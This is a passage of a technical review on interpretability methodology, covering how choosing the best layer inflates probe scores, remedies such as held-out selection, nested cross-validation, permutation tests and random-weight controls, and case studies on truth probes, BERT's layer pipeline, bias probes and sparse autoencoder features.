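The scores are on different scales (some are AUROCs and some accuracies), but sample size clearly explains a lot, and the number of candidates explains very little here. The model that Jeon and colleagues built themselves has 12 stages, the same as the number of layers in the spelling study. Its penalties on the Alzheimer's data were 0.025 with trained weights and 0.080 with random ones, but both were zero on the two movement datasets.

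Layer choice also matters more when scores vary sharply from layer to layer, because a lucky layer can stand out further and a wrong choice lowers the score more. In one of the models that Lee and colleagues tested, layers 17 to 21 all scored above 0.93 and the best reached 0.943, so choosing the wrong one of these five would lower the score by less than 0.013. The sweep in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* was similarly flat near its top. On the Alzheimer's data, by contrast, LuMamba's chosen stage scored 0.145 below the best one.

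Scores can vary little among the best layers but more across the whole model. In the hallucination study, the best single layer scored 0.952 on average across models and datasets, the middle layer 0.941, the last layer 0.918, and a layer a quarter of the way through 0.910. Committing to a poor layer in advance would lower the score in that study far more than picking the best layer would inflate it.

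Whether 0.010 is negligible, as Lee and colleagues call it, depends on the claim. It is tiny compared with the difference between their probes and chance. But their proposed method, which averages the probes from the five best layers, beats the middle layer by 0.013 and the best single layer by 0.002. A shift of 0.010 could account for most of the first advantage and all of the second, although part of the shift may come from the smaller training sets in the stricter analysis, and it may not affect both methods equally. The figures from the spelling study are averages over 16 models, so the inflation in any one model could be larger.

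### Choosing on held-out data

The basic remedy is held-out selection. The researcher

1. divides the examples into training, validation and test sets,
2. trains a probe at every layer on the training set,
3. scores each of them on the validation set and keeps the best layer, and
4. scores that layer once on the test set.

The test examples did not affect the choice of layer, so the chosen layer is no more likely than any other to have scored well on them by luck. Its validation score is still inflated and shouldn't be the paper's headline result.

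*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) shows how large the correction can be when there are many candidates and few independent data points. Robbani tested whether the language model Mistral-7B represents demographic groups, such as Democrats aged 30 to 49, in a way that matches how those groups answer surveys. For each pair of groups, Robbani measured the distance between their answers to Pew Research Center surveys and, at each site, the distance between the model's activations for prompts describing them. A site's score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, so a high score means that groups with similar opinions have similar activations there.

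Robbani calculated this for all 1,024 attention heads. For groups defined by age and party, the best head scored 0.74, but only 0.59 to 0.63 on held-out data. For groups defined by race and religion, the score fell further, from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32. The 153 pairs of age-and-party groups come from only 18 groups, so they provide less evidence than 153 independent pairs would.

The ranges come from two ways of holding data out. In one, Robbani chose the head using three wordings of the prompt and scored it on a fourth. In the other, Robbani chose it on half of the groups, scored it on the other half, and repeated this 200 times. A head that passes the first check works for a new wording but might not work for new groups. The second check is closer to what readers probably care about, though choosing on half as many groups also makes it harder to find the best head. A third version,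 which averaged the three wordings before choosing, gave 0.52 for age and party. The correction therefore also depends on the researcher's choices, which changed the result by about 0.1 here.

Held-out scores also make it fairer to compare pools of different sizes. The best of 1,024 heads has an advantage over the best of 33 residual stream states simply because there are more heads. For religion and party, the best head scored 0.60 and the best residual layer 0.26. Robbani then put both pools through the same held-out selection, along with a third pool of 1,024 random projections of the residual stream, each with as many dimensions as a head. The held-out scores were 0.44 for the heads, 0.17 for the residual layers and 0.18 for the projections, so neither the number of heads nor their smaller dimension explains their lead.

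Choosing a layer on held-out data removes the bias, but the choice is still noisy. Jeon and colleagues measured the advantage of trained over random weights for one model on the Alzheimer's data and got 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in another. Several stages had nearly the same validation score, and the selected stage differed between the two runs.

It also fails if the data are split the wrong way. In an early version of their study, Acharya and colleagues drew their examples from a pool of about 100 words. With a random split, a probe for a word's most frequent letter was 100% accurate in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and its best layer was layer 2. Many words appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probe could memorise them. When the researchers kept each word on one side of the split, accuracy fell to 35.8%, against 30.9% for always guessing the most common answer.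 With 6,000 words split this way, it was 84.5%. As they point out, the versions also differed in the number of examples and layers, so the size of the pool isn't the only possible cause. But a random split would have given the team the wrong score and a poor guide to the right layer.

### Nested cross-validation

A small dataset may not be worth dividing into three fixed parts. Nested cross-validation uses every example for testing while keeping each one out of the choice that affects its own score. With five folds, the researcher

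1. sets one fold aside,
2. runs an ordinary cross-validation at every layer within the other four and picks the best layer,
3. trains a probe at that layer on all four and scores it on the fold set aside, and
4. repeats this for each fold and averages the five scores.

Different folds may pick different layers, say 14, 14, 16, 13 and 14. The average score across folds therefore measures the procedure of sweeping the layers and keeping the best, not the performance of any single layer. This is the right quantity for someone who wants to deploy a detector. A researcher who wants to make a claim about layer 14 can check the spread of choices to see how consistently the sweep selects it.

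Even with cross-validation, it is easy to let the test labels influence the choice of layer. Acharya and colleagues used three folds and chose the layer for each from the scores on the other two. If the folds are A, B and C, the layer for A depended on the scores on B and C, but the probe scored on B had been trained on A and C. The labels in A therefore had some influence on the layer used to test A. The leak is probably weak, and they acknowledge it among the study's limitations. Removing it requires an inner round of training for each outer fold, which Lee and colleagues did with five outer and three inner folds. Simple probes are fast to fit (they scored every layer on 5,000 examples in about 30 seconds), so there is little reason to skip the inner round for probes. It takes longer for steering experiments, because the model has to generate new text for each candidate layer.

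### A test for the best of many sites

Held-out data give an honest estimate of how strong an effect is. To ask whether there is any effect at all, a researcher can keep all the data together and compare the best site with the best site in shuffled data. This is the max-statistic permutation test, which neuroscientists have long used on brain scans. The researcher

1. calculates the score at every site and notes the highest,
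2. shuffles the labels, using the same shuffle for every site, and again notes the highest score,
3. repeats the shuffling a thousand times or more, and
4. takes as the p-value the share of shuffles whose highest score is at least as high as the real one.

Applying each shuffle to all the layers preserves the correlations between them. If 32 layers are nearly copies of one another, the best layer's score on shuffled data will be barely higher than a typical layer's, and the test will be only slightly stricter than a test of a single layer. If the layers are unrelated, the test will be about as strict as a Bonferroni correction. The researcher doesn't need to know how correlated the layers are.

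Robbani shuffled the group labels 2,000 times for each of six kinds of group. In shuffled data a typical head should have a correlation near zero, but the correlation at the best of the 1,024 heads averaged between 0.21 and 0.32, depending on the kind of group. Its 95th percentile also varied by kind, from 0.34 to 0.46. So a correlation of 0.40 at the best head could be noise, though it would look respectable on its own. With the real labels, the best head's correlation passed the test for all six kinds, with p-values below 0.0005 for four of them and of 0.0025 and 0.0155 for the other two.

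A significant maximum is not enough to identify a particular layer or head. For groups defined by race and religion, the best head passed with p = 0.0155. But when Robbani repeated the selection on 200 random halves of the groups, no head was chosen more than 22 times. For groups defined by religion and party, head 16 in layer 11 was chosen 87 times. The test therefore supports the claim that some head reflects how racial and religious groups differ, but not a claim about which one.

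### One effect at layer 11, with two p-values

Robbani also ran an activation patching experiment whose result is clear only if the layer counts as fixed beforehand. In a prompt about one group, Robbani replaced the outputs of all 32 attention heads in a layer, at a token that names the group's identity, with those from a prompt about another group. Robbani did this for each of the 32 layers, one layer at a time, and measured how far the model's answers moved towards the other group's real survey answers.

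For groups defined by race and political ideology, the strongest effect was at layer 11. Its p-value was 0.0020 when layer 11 was tested alone and 0.066 when it was tested as the best of 32 layers. The data and the effect are the same in both tests, but only the second accounts for the possibility that another layer could have had the strongest effect.

Robbani prefers the first, because the earlier analysis of attention heads had singled out layer 11. This argument is fair, since that analysis used no patching results, but it isn't conclusive, because Robbani first noticed the head in layer 11 when it kept appearing in top-ten lists for the same model and groups. Robbani also tested layers 11 and 1 for all six kinds of group, and p = 0.0020 remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for those 12 tests. No kind of group had an effect that remained significant after correction for all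 32 layers. The effect at layer 11 is probably real, but the evidence for it depends on accepting Robbani's account of how the layer was chosen.

The two p-values also suggest that the 32 layers behaved almost like independent tests, unlike neighbouring states of the residual stream. A Bonferroni correction would multiply 0.0020 by 32 and give about 0.064, almost the same p-value as the max-statistic test. This is probably because the patch replaced only what one layer's heads contributed at one token, not the running total that neighbouring layers share. If so, sweeps over components may need a much heavier correction than sweeps over the residual stream.

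How the test counted the data mattered even more than the search over layers. The experiment used 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions per pair, for 240 measurements in all. When Robbani treated these as independent, the best of the 32 layers had p = 0.0005. But the 20 questions for a pair share the same two identity prompts, so the main analysis averages them and treats the 12 pairs as the data. It then reverses the signs of the 12 averages in all 4,096 possible combinations and calculates how often the result is as strong as the real one. This analysis raised the p-value to 0.066. A max-statistic test corrects for the number of layers searched, but it gives the wrong answer if the researcher treats related measurements as independent.

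### An untrained network as a control

Shuffling the labels shows what a search finds when the activations have no relation to the property. It doesn't show whether the model learned anything, because even a network with random weights carries information about its input. Sentences with different words produce different activations at every layer, whatever the weights are, and a probe may be able to use those differences. Running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network controls for this.

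Jeon and colleagues also tested every model with random weights, and found that these often did as well as trained ones. In classifying stages of sleep, three of the six models scored higher with random weights. LuMamba, for example, had an accuracy of 0.565 with trained weights and 0.601 with random ones. In the model the researchers built themselves, an early stage beat the output by 0.202 on one of the movement tasks, and this advantage survived held-out selection. With random weights it was still 0.183, so the early stage really was better, but almost entirely because of the model's design rather than its training.

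One untrained copy is not enough for a precise comparison. The scores of two untrained copies of the same model, with different random weights, differed by 0.030 on average. In one case they were 0.857 and 0.741, so the gain from training would have looked small compared with the first copy and large compared with the second.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this control into a formal test. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and looked for brain activity that matched the emotions in them. They found some using the standard analysis of the time, which tested each small volume of the brain separately without correcting for the number of tests.

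The paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers gave it random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. For every layer, they took the main directions in which the activations vary and correlated each one with whether the review was positive. With so many layers and directions to test, a number of the correlations came out "significant" at p < 0.05, even though the network was untrained. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple tests, and they describe this as the easy case because a standard correction would remove these results.

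Probes trained on the same random network also predicted the sentiment of a review better than chance. A correction for multiple tests may not remove this result, because it only screens out results that luck could produce, and this one may well be stronger than that. Reviews that contain the word "terrible" are mostly negative, and random weights don't erase the word. The probes' accuracy is therefore not evidence of what BERT learned, even though the statistics are fine.

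The remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is to apply the whole method to B networks with random weights and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 can be enough to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. If the researcher chose the best layer in the trained network, they have to run the same sweep on each random network and use its best score in the comparison. Otherwise they are comparing the best of 32 scores from the trained network with a single score from each random one.

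The paper tries the test on three probing tasks with 100 random networks each, comparing the networks layer by layer.

- For sentiment, the probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT. Compared with random networks, no layer was significantly better, although the later layers showed a rising trend.
- For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), only the middle layers stayed significantly above the random networks, and by much less than they had beaten a simple baseline.
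- For the location of places on a map, the researchers used Pythia-160M, a small language model. They kept its trained token vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The token vectors alone already explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was clear.

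With 1,000 sentences and averaged activations, the sentiment probe can't separate what BERT learned from what can be predicted from the words alone, so its result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. In the other two results, every layer does better than chance, but only BERT's middle layers stand out against random layers for parts of speech, and only Pythia's late layers do for locations.

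Fully randomising a very large model takes a lot of compute, but randomising a single block or using a checkpoint saved early in training takes less. A control that keeps the token vectors shows what the layers add to the words, while one that randomises everything shows what training adds as a whole. If a paper reports only that a result is "above the random baseline", readers can't tell which comparison was made.

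Held-out selection and corrected p-values can reduce ordinary estimation error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes that error from three problems these methods don't fix. The best explanation of the kind being considered may still fit the network badly. Several incompatible explanations may fit it equally well. And the researcher may have measured one thing and claimed another, for example by showing that a probe can read a property at layer 14 and concluding that the network computes it there. A larger test set would make the researcher more confident in that conclusion without testing it.

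## Probes: the same score at two layers can mean different things

Probes at layers 6 and 16 can both score 0.99 at separating true statements from false ones and still detect different things. The difference may appear only when the researcher tests them on another kind of sentence. Sentences with the word "not" have caused the most trouble. Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2023 that truth probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones. The choice of layer explains much of this failure, though researchers have since blamed the probes, the training data and the models.

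### A truth probe that turns upside down

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Google's Gemma family. Each probe is a logistic regression on the residual stream at the final token, which is the full stop in the main experiments. Its learned weights define a "truth direction", along which activations move as statements go from false to true. The researchers wrote nine sets of statements that take progressively more work to check, then trained the probes on 70% of each set and tested them on the rest.

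| Statements | Example | Where a probe can read their truth in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | "The city of Paris is in France." | Almost perfectly from layer 4 |
| Negated facts | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | Early to middle layers |
| Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle layers |
| Counting over two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | Early to middle layers |
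| Counting over five or six cities (two sets) | Exactly two of these five cities are in Germany | Later layers, less well |
| Arithmetic with one, two or three operations (three sets) | "37 + 15 = 52." | Later layers |

Each entry in the last column describes a probe trained and tested on the same kind of statement. Poulis and colleagues also tested the probes for simple facts on negated facts at the same layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the AUROC was close to 0 at layers 4 to 10, meaning that the probes ranked almost every false negated statement above almost every true one. By the middle layers, probes trained on the same simple facts separated true negated statements from false ones well.

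A score near 0 on the negated statements means the probe separates true from false almost perfectly but with the labels reversed, whereas a score near 0.5 would mean it had found nothing useful in them. Suppose the probe at layer 6 responds to whether the city and the country belong together. Its output is high for "Paris is in France", which is true. "Paris is not in Australia" is also true, but the output is low because Paris and Australia don't belong together.

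The scores on simple facts don't show any of this, since they are about as good at layer 6 as at layer 16. A rule that picks the best layer and breaks ties by taking the earliest, like some of those described earlier, could easily pick a layer where the probe inverts. Choosing the layer on held-out statements would not help if those statements were also all affirmative.

### Two directions that change places

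Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, had already explained the failure on negated statements geometrically. They found that true and false statements separate within a plane defined by two directions. The general truth direction runs from false to true however the statement is worded. The polarity direction runs from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. (Polarity here means whether a statement is affirmative or negated.)

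A little algebra shows how the balance between them decides what a probe does. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, builds both directions from averages. Let t_A be the average activation of true affirmative statements minus that of false ones, and t_N the same difference for negated statements. Up to a scaling factor, the general direction t_G and the polarity direction t_P are

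t_G = (t_A + t_N) / 2 and t_P = (t_A − t_N) / 2

A probe trained only on affirmative statements looks along t_A, which equals t_G + t_P. The truth of negated statements runs along t_N, which equals t_G − t_P. Whether the probe transfers depends on whether these two point the same way, and

t_A · t_N = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe works if the general direction is longer than the polarity direction. If the two are equally long, t_A and t_N are at right angles and the probe does little better than guessing. If the polarity direction is longer, the product is negative and the probe labels negated statements backwards. The formula is exact for differences of averages but only a guide for logistic regression, which weights the activations differently.

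Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in Llama-3.1-8B's activations each direction explains at each layer. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 0.38 of it and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12, they explained about 0.33 each. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the polarity direction, whose share was falling. The transfer test found an inverted probe at layer 7 and a working one at layer 16, as the algebra predicts.

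Three years earlier, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had seen the same change in direction across layers in a different model, LLaMA-2-13B, though they judged it by eye from plots. They plotted statements about cities together with their negations. The directions separating true from false statements in the two sets were opposite at layer 6, at right angles at layer 11, and the same at layer 15. Most of the paper's plots for this model use layer 15, but the plot that illustrates the mismatch uses layer 12, as noted in its caption, and layer 15 would have shown little mismatch.

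Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers hold something like "close association" and that a more abstract notion of truth becomes prominent later. Predictions from the larger LLaMA-2-70B fit this. After "The city of Paris is not in", it gives "France" the highest probability of any country, so likely text tends to be false when the sentence contains "not". Poulis and colleagues say instead that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity. But polarity never varies in a training set of simple facts, so a probe can't learn it from one, and "close association" seems the better description.

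### What happens to the two-dimensional claim

Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12. Poulis and colleagues therefore conclude that the two-dimensional truth subspace "seems to reflect a stage of transition" in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions. On this reading, layer 12 is where one direction replaces the other.

The evidence for a transition in Llama-3.1-8B is good. The shares cross at layer 12, the transfer scores change from inverted to correct at about the expected depth, and Marks and Tegmark saw the same sequence in another model. But Poulis and colleagues report the split between the two directions only for Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly newer version of the Llama 3 model that the 2024 paper tested.

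Bürger and colleagues' claim is also narrower than their paper's title suggests. On the slides for their conference talk, they explain that "universal" means the representation can be found in multiple language models, and they had found it in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma. They did not claim that it looks the same at every layer, and their account would predict the equal shares at layer 12. The new measurements refute only a stronger reading, in which the plane describes how these models represent truth in general.

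If the two-dimensional stage is brief, it is surprising that one team found it in several models. Their choice of layer may explain this. According to Poulis and colleagues, the team's 2024 paper used the layer with the highest ratio of variance between true and false statements to variance within each class. Calculating that ratio on one kind of statement at a time counts separation along the polarity direction as much as separation along the general one, so the rule may favour layers where both are strong. When Poulis and colleagues calculated the ratio for their own nine sets of statements, it peaked at different layers for different sets.

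The lie detector that Bürger and colleagues built on their finding is largely unaffected by this, because its results don't depend on what happens at layer 16. They trained it on both affirmative and negated statements so that it could separate the two directions. *Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more realistic lies, where ordinary logistic regression reached 79%.

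Poulis and colleagues also go further than their data when they say that the model has not yet computed the truth direction in the early layers, because an inverted probe doesn't show that the direction is missing. Vicidomini tested layer 14 of a small 28-layer Qwen2.5 model, a layer chosen using affirmative statements. A direction fitted to affirmative statements scored 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, built from both kinds of statement at the same layer, scored 0.954 on the negated ones. The layer therefore contained a usable general truth direction that a probe trained only on affirmative statements missed. The same may be true at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the general direction is weak but not absent.

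A researcher can avoid the inversion by probing a later layer or by training on both kinds of sentence. Training on both looks safer, because the depth at which the changeover happens varies between models. Halfway through the Qwen model, at layer 14 of 28, the polarity direction still dominates. The cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415, so if the two vectors are about equally long, the squared length of t_P is about 2.4 times that of t_G. Halfway through Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 16, the general direction is already stronger. In LLaMA-2-13B, the two kinds of statement already lined up at layer 15 of 40.

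Bürger and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply, but Bürger did answer a related question on the Alignment Forum before the 2026 paper. A reader asked whether the general direction is a basic feature of the model or a blend of several, and Bürger answered that the team could not rule out a blend. Bürger added that the direction had held up under several changes to the text's topic, wording and setting, but that more tests were needed. Poulis and colleagues later changed the layer instead of the text.

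A related dispute has the same problem. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question whether probes are to blame for failures on negation, and suggest that the model matters more than the type of probe. They compared Llama models of different sizes, each at its own best layer (33 in the 70-billion-parameter model, and 12 or 13 in smaller ones), and counted any AUROC above 0.5 on negated statements as a success. But in a single model the score can go from near 0 to near 1 within a few layers. One model may fail and another succeed partly because their chosen layers are on different sides of this change, and comparing one layer per model can't distinguish this from a real difference between the models.

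### Truth appears at different depths for different statements

As with negation, a single layer can give a partial picture of arithmetic. For sums with one operation, Poulis and colleagues report an AUROC of only about 0.65 at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers who studied only that layer would find that the model represents the truth of facts but hardly that of arithmetic. At layer 25, a probe trained on the same sums classifies them well and also transfers to simple, negated and joined facts, with an average AUROC of 0.96. From that layer alone, researchers could reasonably report that the model represents truth in a way common to facts and simple arithmetic.

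Probes still do poorly in some cases at deeper layers. At layer 25, a probe trained on five-city counting statements scored only 0.82 on new five-city statements, and one trained on two-city statements scored 0.57 on them. The drop appears as soon as the list reaches three cities. Poulis and colleagues think the model can check both cities when there are two, and that real counting begins at three. They acknowledge that the harder statements are also longer, so length could be part of the reason.

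The wording of the prompt also affects the results. In another experiment, they put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple, negated and joined facts, the truth directions found with this prompt were almost at right angles to those found without it. Probes trained without the question lost a lot of accuracy at some layers when tested with it. For the two-city counting statements, adding the question also meant that truth became readable at a later layer. Replacing the question with a sentence of random words changed the directions too, but by less. A claim such as "truth becomes readable at layer 4" therefore applies to a particular prompt as well as a particular model.

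The component a probe reads from can matter as much as the layer. In 14 small models, Vicidomini found that the layer where a single direction best separates true from false ranged from about 36% to 63% of the way through the model. At the best layer of the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, a direction fitted to the residual stream scored 0.787, while one fitted to what the attention heads add at that layer scored 0.887.

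The full stop at the end of each statement also affected the results. With it, a true statement and its false partner have the same last token, so before the first layer a probe can only guess and scores exactly 0.5. Without it, the last token is the answer itself, and the score before the first layer averaged 0.534 across six models. More importantly, leaving out the full stop reduced the average advantage of a full probe over a single direction from 0.094 to 0.016. A researcher who left it out would have concluded that truth takes up a single direction in nearly every model, when the method was partly detecting the identity of the last word.

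### An older dispute: where BERT keeps its grammar

Researchers had argued about what a layer's probe score means long before they began probing for truth. Language software used to label each word as a noun, verb and so on, then parse the sentence, work out who did what to whom, and finally decide which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* whether BERT goes through similar stages from its early layers to its late ones.

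They used two other measures instead of picking the best layer for each task. They argued that a probe at one layer can mislead because the information may be spread over several layers and the model may discard some of it later.

For one of them, they trained a probe on a weighted mix of all the layers and let it learn the weights s(ℓ). The average of the layer numbers under these weights,

Σ ℓ × s(ℓ),

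tells where the probe found the most useful information. For the other, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the gain Δ(ℓ) from adding layer ℓ. The expected layer,

Σ ℓ × Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ),

is roughly the depth at which the probe first gets a typical example right.

In the 24-layer version of BERT, both measures put the tasks in the traditional order: parts of speech, then phrases and grammatical dependencies, then semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference. But the measures gave different depths for many tasks, with the largest gains in layers 1 to 7 and the learned weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20.

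Suppose, for example, that adding layer 2 raises the score by 8 points, because most cases are easy, and adding layer 15 raises it by 2 points by solving the hard ones. The expected layer is (2 × 8 + 15 × 2) / 10 = 4.6. But if the easy cases are still readable at layer 15, the probe that uses every layer may put most of its weight on that layer. Someone asking where BERT "does" this task could then get layer 5 or layer 15, depending on the measure, and both answers would be valid.

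Tenney and colleagues called their work exploratory and noted that finding a pattern with a probe doesn't show how the model uses it. The order also held only on average. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto a city. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after the probes had identified Toronto as what was smoked, so a supposedly later stage came before an earlier one.

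In a follow-up study, *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) tested a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one on Dutch text. They found roughly the same progression, but it was less neat. The multilingual model's most informative layers came consistently earlier, even though both models have 12 layers.

They also looked inside a single task, labelling parts of speech. For 85% of the words, all 26 probes (one for each layer of each model, plus the starting vectors) gave the right label. On the remaining 1,720 words, accuracy for small closed classes, such as determiners, improved until about layer 6 and then held steady. Accuracy for verbs kept improving for longer than for nouns, and accuracy for adjectives and adverbs fell in the later layers. Probes at two layers could therefore have the same overall accuracy but make different mistakes, and "part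 of speech peaks at layer 6" would be true of the average but not of most classes.

For this reason, de Vries and colleagues suggest combining layers instead of selecting one. This is probably sensible for grammar, where different layers are good at different things. It made little difference for truth in the small Qwen model, where Vicidomini's three attempts to use every layer at once changed the AUROC by −0.015 to +0.019 compared with the best single layer.

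In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined the original claim and found the evidence for a layered pipeline inconclusive. They used a probe that also accounted for token positions, random seeds and stages of training, and found stronger regularities there than across layers. They argued that layer depth may be the wrong way to explain how BERT is organised.

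Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2021 with a method called amnesic probing. The researcher trains a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removes from the activations the direction that the probe uses, and repeats this until no linear probe can find the property. The model then runs on the altered activations, and the researcher measures how much worse it predicts words. In BERT, removing the properties that probes read most accurately did not reliably do the most damage. Probe accuracy therefore can't be used to rank layers by how much the model relies on the property at each one, and the same problem affects the choice of which layer to steer.

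Most of this dispute was about what researchers could conclude from the curves. Tenney and colleagues' order has held up fairly well as a description of when each kind of information becomes easy to read, but it was never well supported as an account of where BERT carries out each step.

### When the layer hardly matters

Some conclusions hold at any reasonable layer. Marks and Tegmark say that their plots look much the same from the early-middle to the late-middle layers, with the plot of negated statements as the known exception. But a curve can also be flat because the test is too easy to reveal differences between layers.

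In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) trained probes to tell which demographic group a sentence refers to, using pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". The probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on all 24 combinations of six models and four attributes (gender, race, religion and age). In GPT-2 Small and BERT, the score was close to 1 at every layer.

Their theory explains why such scores carry so little information. If the activations of each group form a bell-shaped cluster, and s is the distance between the two centres measured in units of the spread within a cluster, the best possible AUROC is

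Φ(s / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At s = 4 this is already 0.998. Hai and Li estimated separations between about 8 and 40, all of which round to 1.000. One layer could separate the groups five times as widely as another and get the same score.

They then made the task harder by using sentences of which only 30% mention the attribute. The rest are neutral, and their labels are unrelated to their content. Even a perfect probe can't reach an AUROC of 1 on this task, because AUROC measures how often the probe correctly ranks a random sentence from one class against a random sentence from the other. In 9% of such pairs both sentences mention the attribute, and in 42% only one does. A perfect probe ranks nearly all of these correctly. In the other 49% both sentences are neutral, so it ranks only half of them correctly, by chance. The best possible AUROC is therefore about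 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755. The same reasoning gives the best possible score for smaller separations.

| Separation s | Every sentence mentions the attribute | 30% of sentences do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.647 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.722 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.755 |
| 40 | 1.000 | 0.755 |

The harder test distinguishes a separation of 4 from one of 10, which the easy test barely does, but it also has a ceiling. The real probes scored between 0.67 and 0.73, and Hai and Li attribute the shortfall to training on only 300 sentences. Layers may therefore differ on this test partly because the attribute is easier to learn from a small sample at some layers than at others.

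Across two models and four attributes, the last layer was never the best, and the best layer beat it by 0.9 to 6.0 points. The best layer was layer 1 or 2 in five of the eight model-attribute combinations. The smallest gains could be partly due to picking the highest of a dozen scores, but a gain of 6 points is probably too large to explain that way.

Hai and Li advise avoiding the last layer and scanning the others in each model. They say the early layers did so well because the evidence consists of particular words, such as "he" and "she", and early layers hold the clearest record of which words a sentence contains. A probe at layer 1 may detect those words best without revealing whether the model associates doctors with men. The best layer for that question could be quite different, and a researcher would need sentences in which no single word gives away the group.

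## Sparse dictionaries: features found at one layer only

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) appeal to researchers who haven't yet decided what to look for, a decision they would have to make before training a probe. An SAE produces its own list of features, often tens of thousands of them. The list covers only the layer whose activations the SAE learned to reconstruct, but it is easy to mistake for an inventory of the whole model.

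### What the training covers, and what it costs

An SAE's encoder computes a strength zᵢ for each feature, and its decoder rebuilds the layer's activation vector from them:

x̂ = b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₖwₖ

Here b is a constant and wᵢ is the direction for feature i. Training uses no other layer, so a distinction that the model hasn't yet computed at layer 5 gets no feature there, however important it becomes by layer 20. Features are also numbered separately at each layer, so feature 812 at layer 5 has no particular connection with feature 812 at layer 6.

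Training a dictionary for every layer takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and vectors of 768 numbers, and a popular set of SAEs for it has 24,576 features per layer. The encoder and decoder each need 768 × 24,576 weights, so one layer's SAE has about 38 million and all twelve have about 453 million, nearly four times as many as the model. Training each SAE also takes a lot of text. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) used a billion tokens to train each of the dictionaries it compared.

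This cost is why many researchers settle for published SAEs. Some collections now cover every layer of a model, but users need to know what the features mean. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) preferred models with ready-made SAEs to save on training. They stopped at the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 because nobody had published feature descriptions for the 27-billion-parameter version.

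### Features that respond to a single word

Some SAE features respond to one word and its variants, such as "Manhattan" or "climb, climbed, climbing". These features are useful for comparing layers because anyone can check what they stand for. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched for such features among 3.9 million from six models. They looked at the 20 tokens that activated each feature most strongly. A feature qualified if its second-highest activation was at least 30% below its highest and at least 60% of the 20 tokens were forms of the same complete word.

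In GPT-2 small, 364 features qualified, and 331 of them (91%) were in layer 0, the first layer. Layer 1 had 17, and no later layer had more than four. Someone who studied only layer 6 would have found two such features among 24,576 and could reasonably have reported that GPT-2 small has almost none.

The rest of layer 0's dictionary also differs greatly from layer 1's. Cho and colleagues counted a feature as matched if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 with that of some feature in the next layer. In GPT-2 small, 86.8% of layer-0 features had no match in layer 1, but only 16.0% of layer-1 features had none in layer 2. In Gemma-2-2B the figures were 82.8% and 51.9%, and the unmatched share fell below 5% in later layers. A dictionary from the middle of Gemma, unlike one from layer 0, may therefore describe neighbouring layers fairly well.

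Single-word features seem to be spread much more evenly in Gemma-2-2B, where no layer has more than 6% of them. Cho and colleagues conclude that the concentration in layer 0 is specific to GPT-2. However, they used a different detector for Gemma, and it would have hidden a concentration like GPT-2's. It compares each feature's direction with the model's token vectors and keeps only features in the top 1% of their layer on one measure. Each layer has 16,384 features, so at most about 164 can pass, and layers 1 and 2 come close to that limit with 156 and 157.

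### What happens when a researcher deletes one

Cho and colleagues then tested whether the models use these features. Wherever a feature was active, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream and measured how far the model's score for the feature's word fell. They compared the drop with the effect of deleting other features of similar strength. They did this at every layer for seven combinations of model and SAE collection, which makes 208 layer conditions, and the drop was significant in 178 after correction for multiple tests. (For GPT-2 they tested a single layer, which is not part of this count.)

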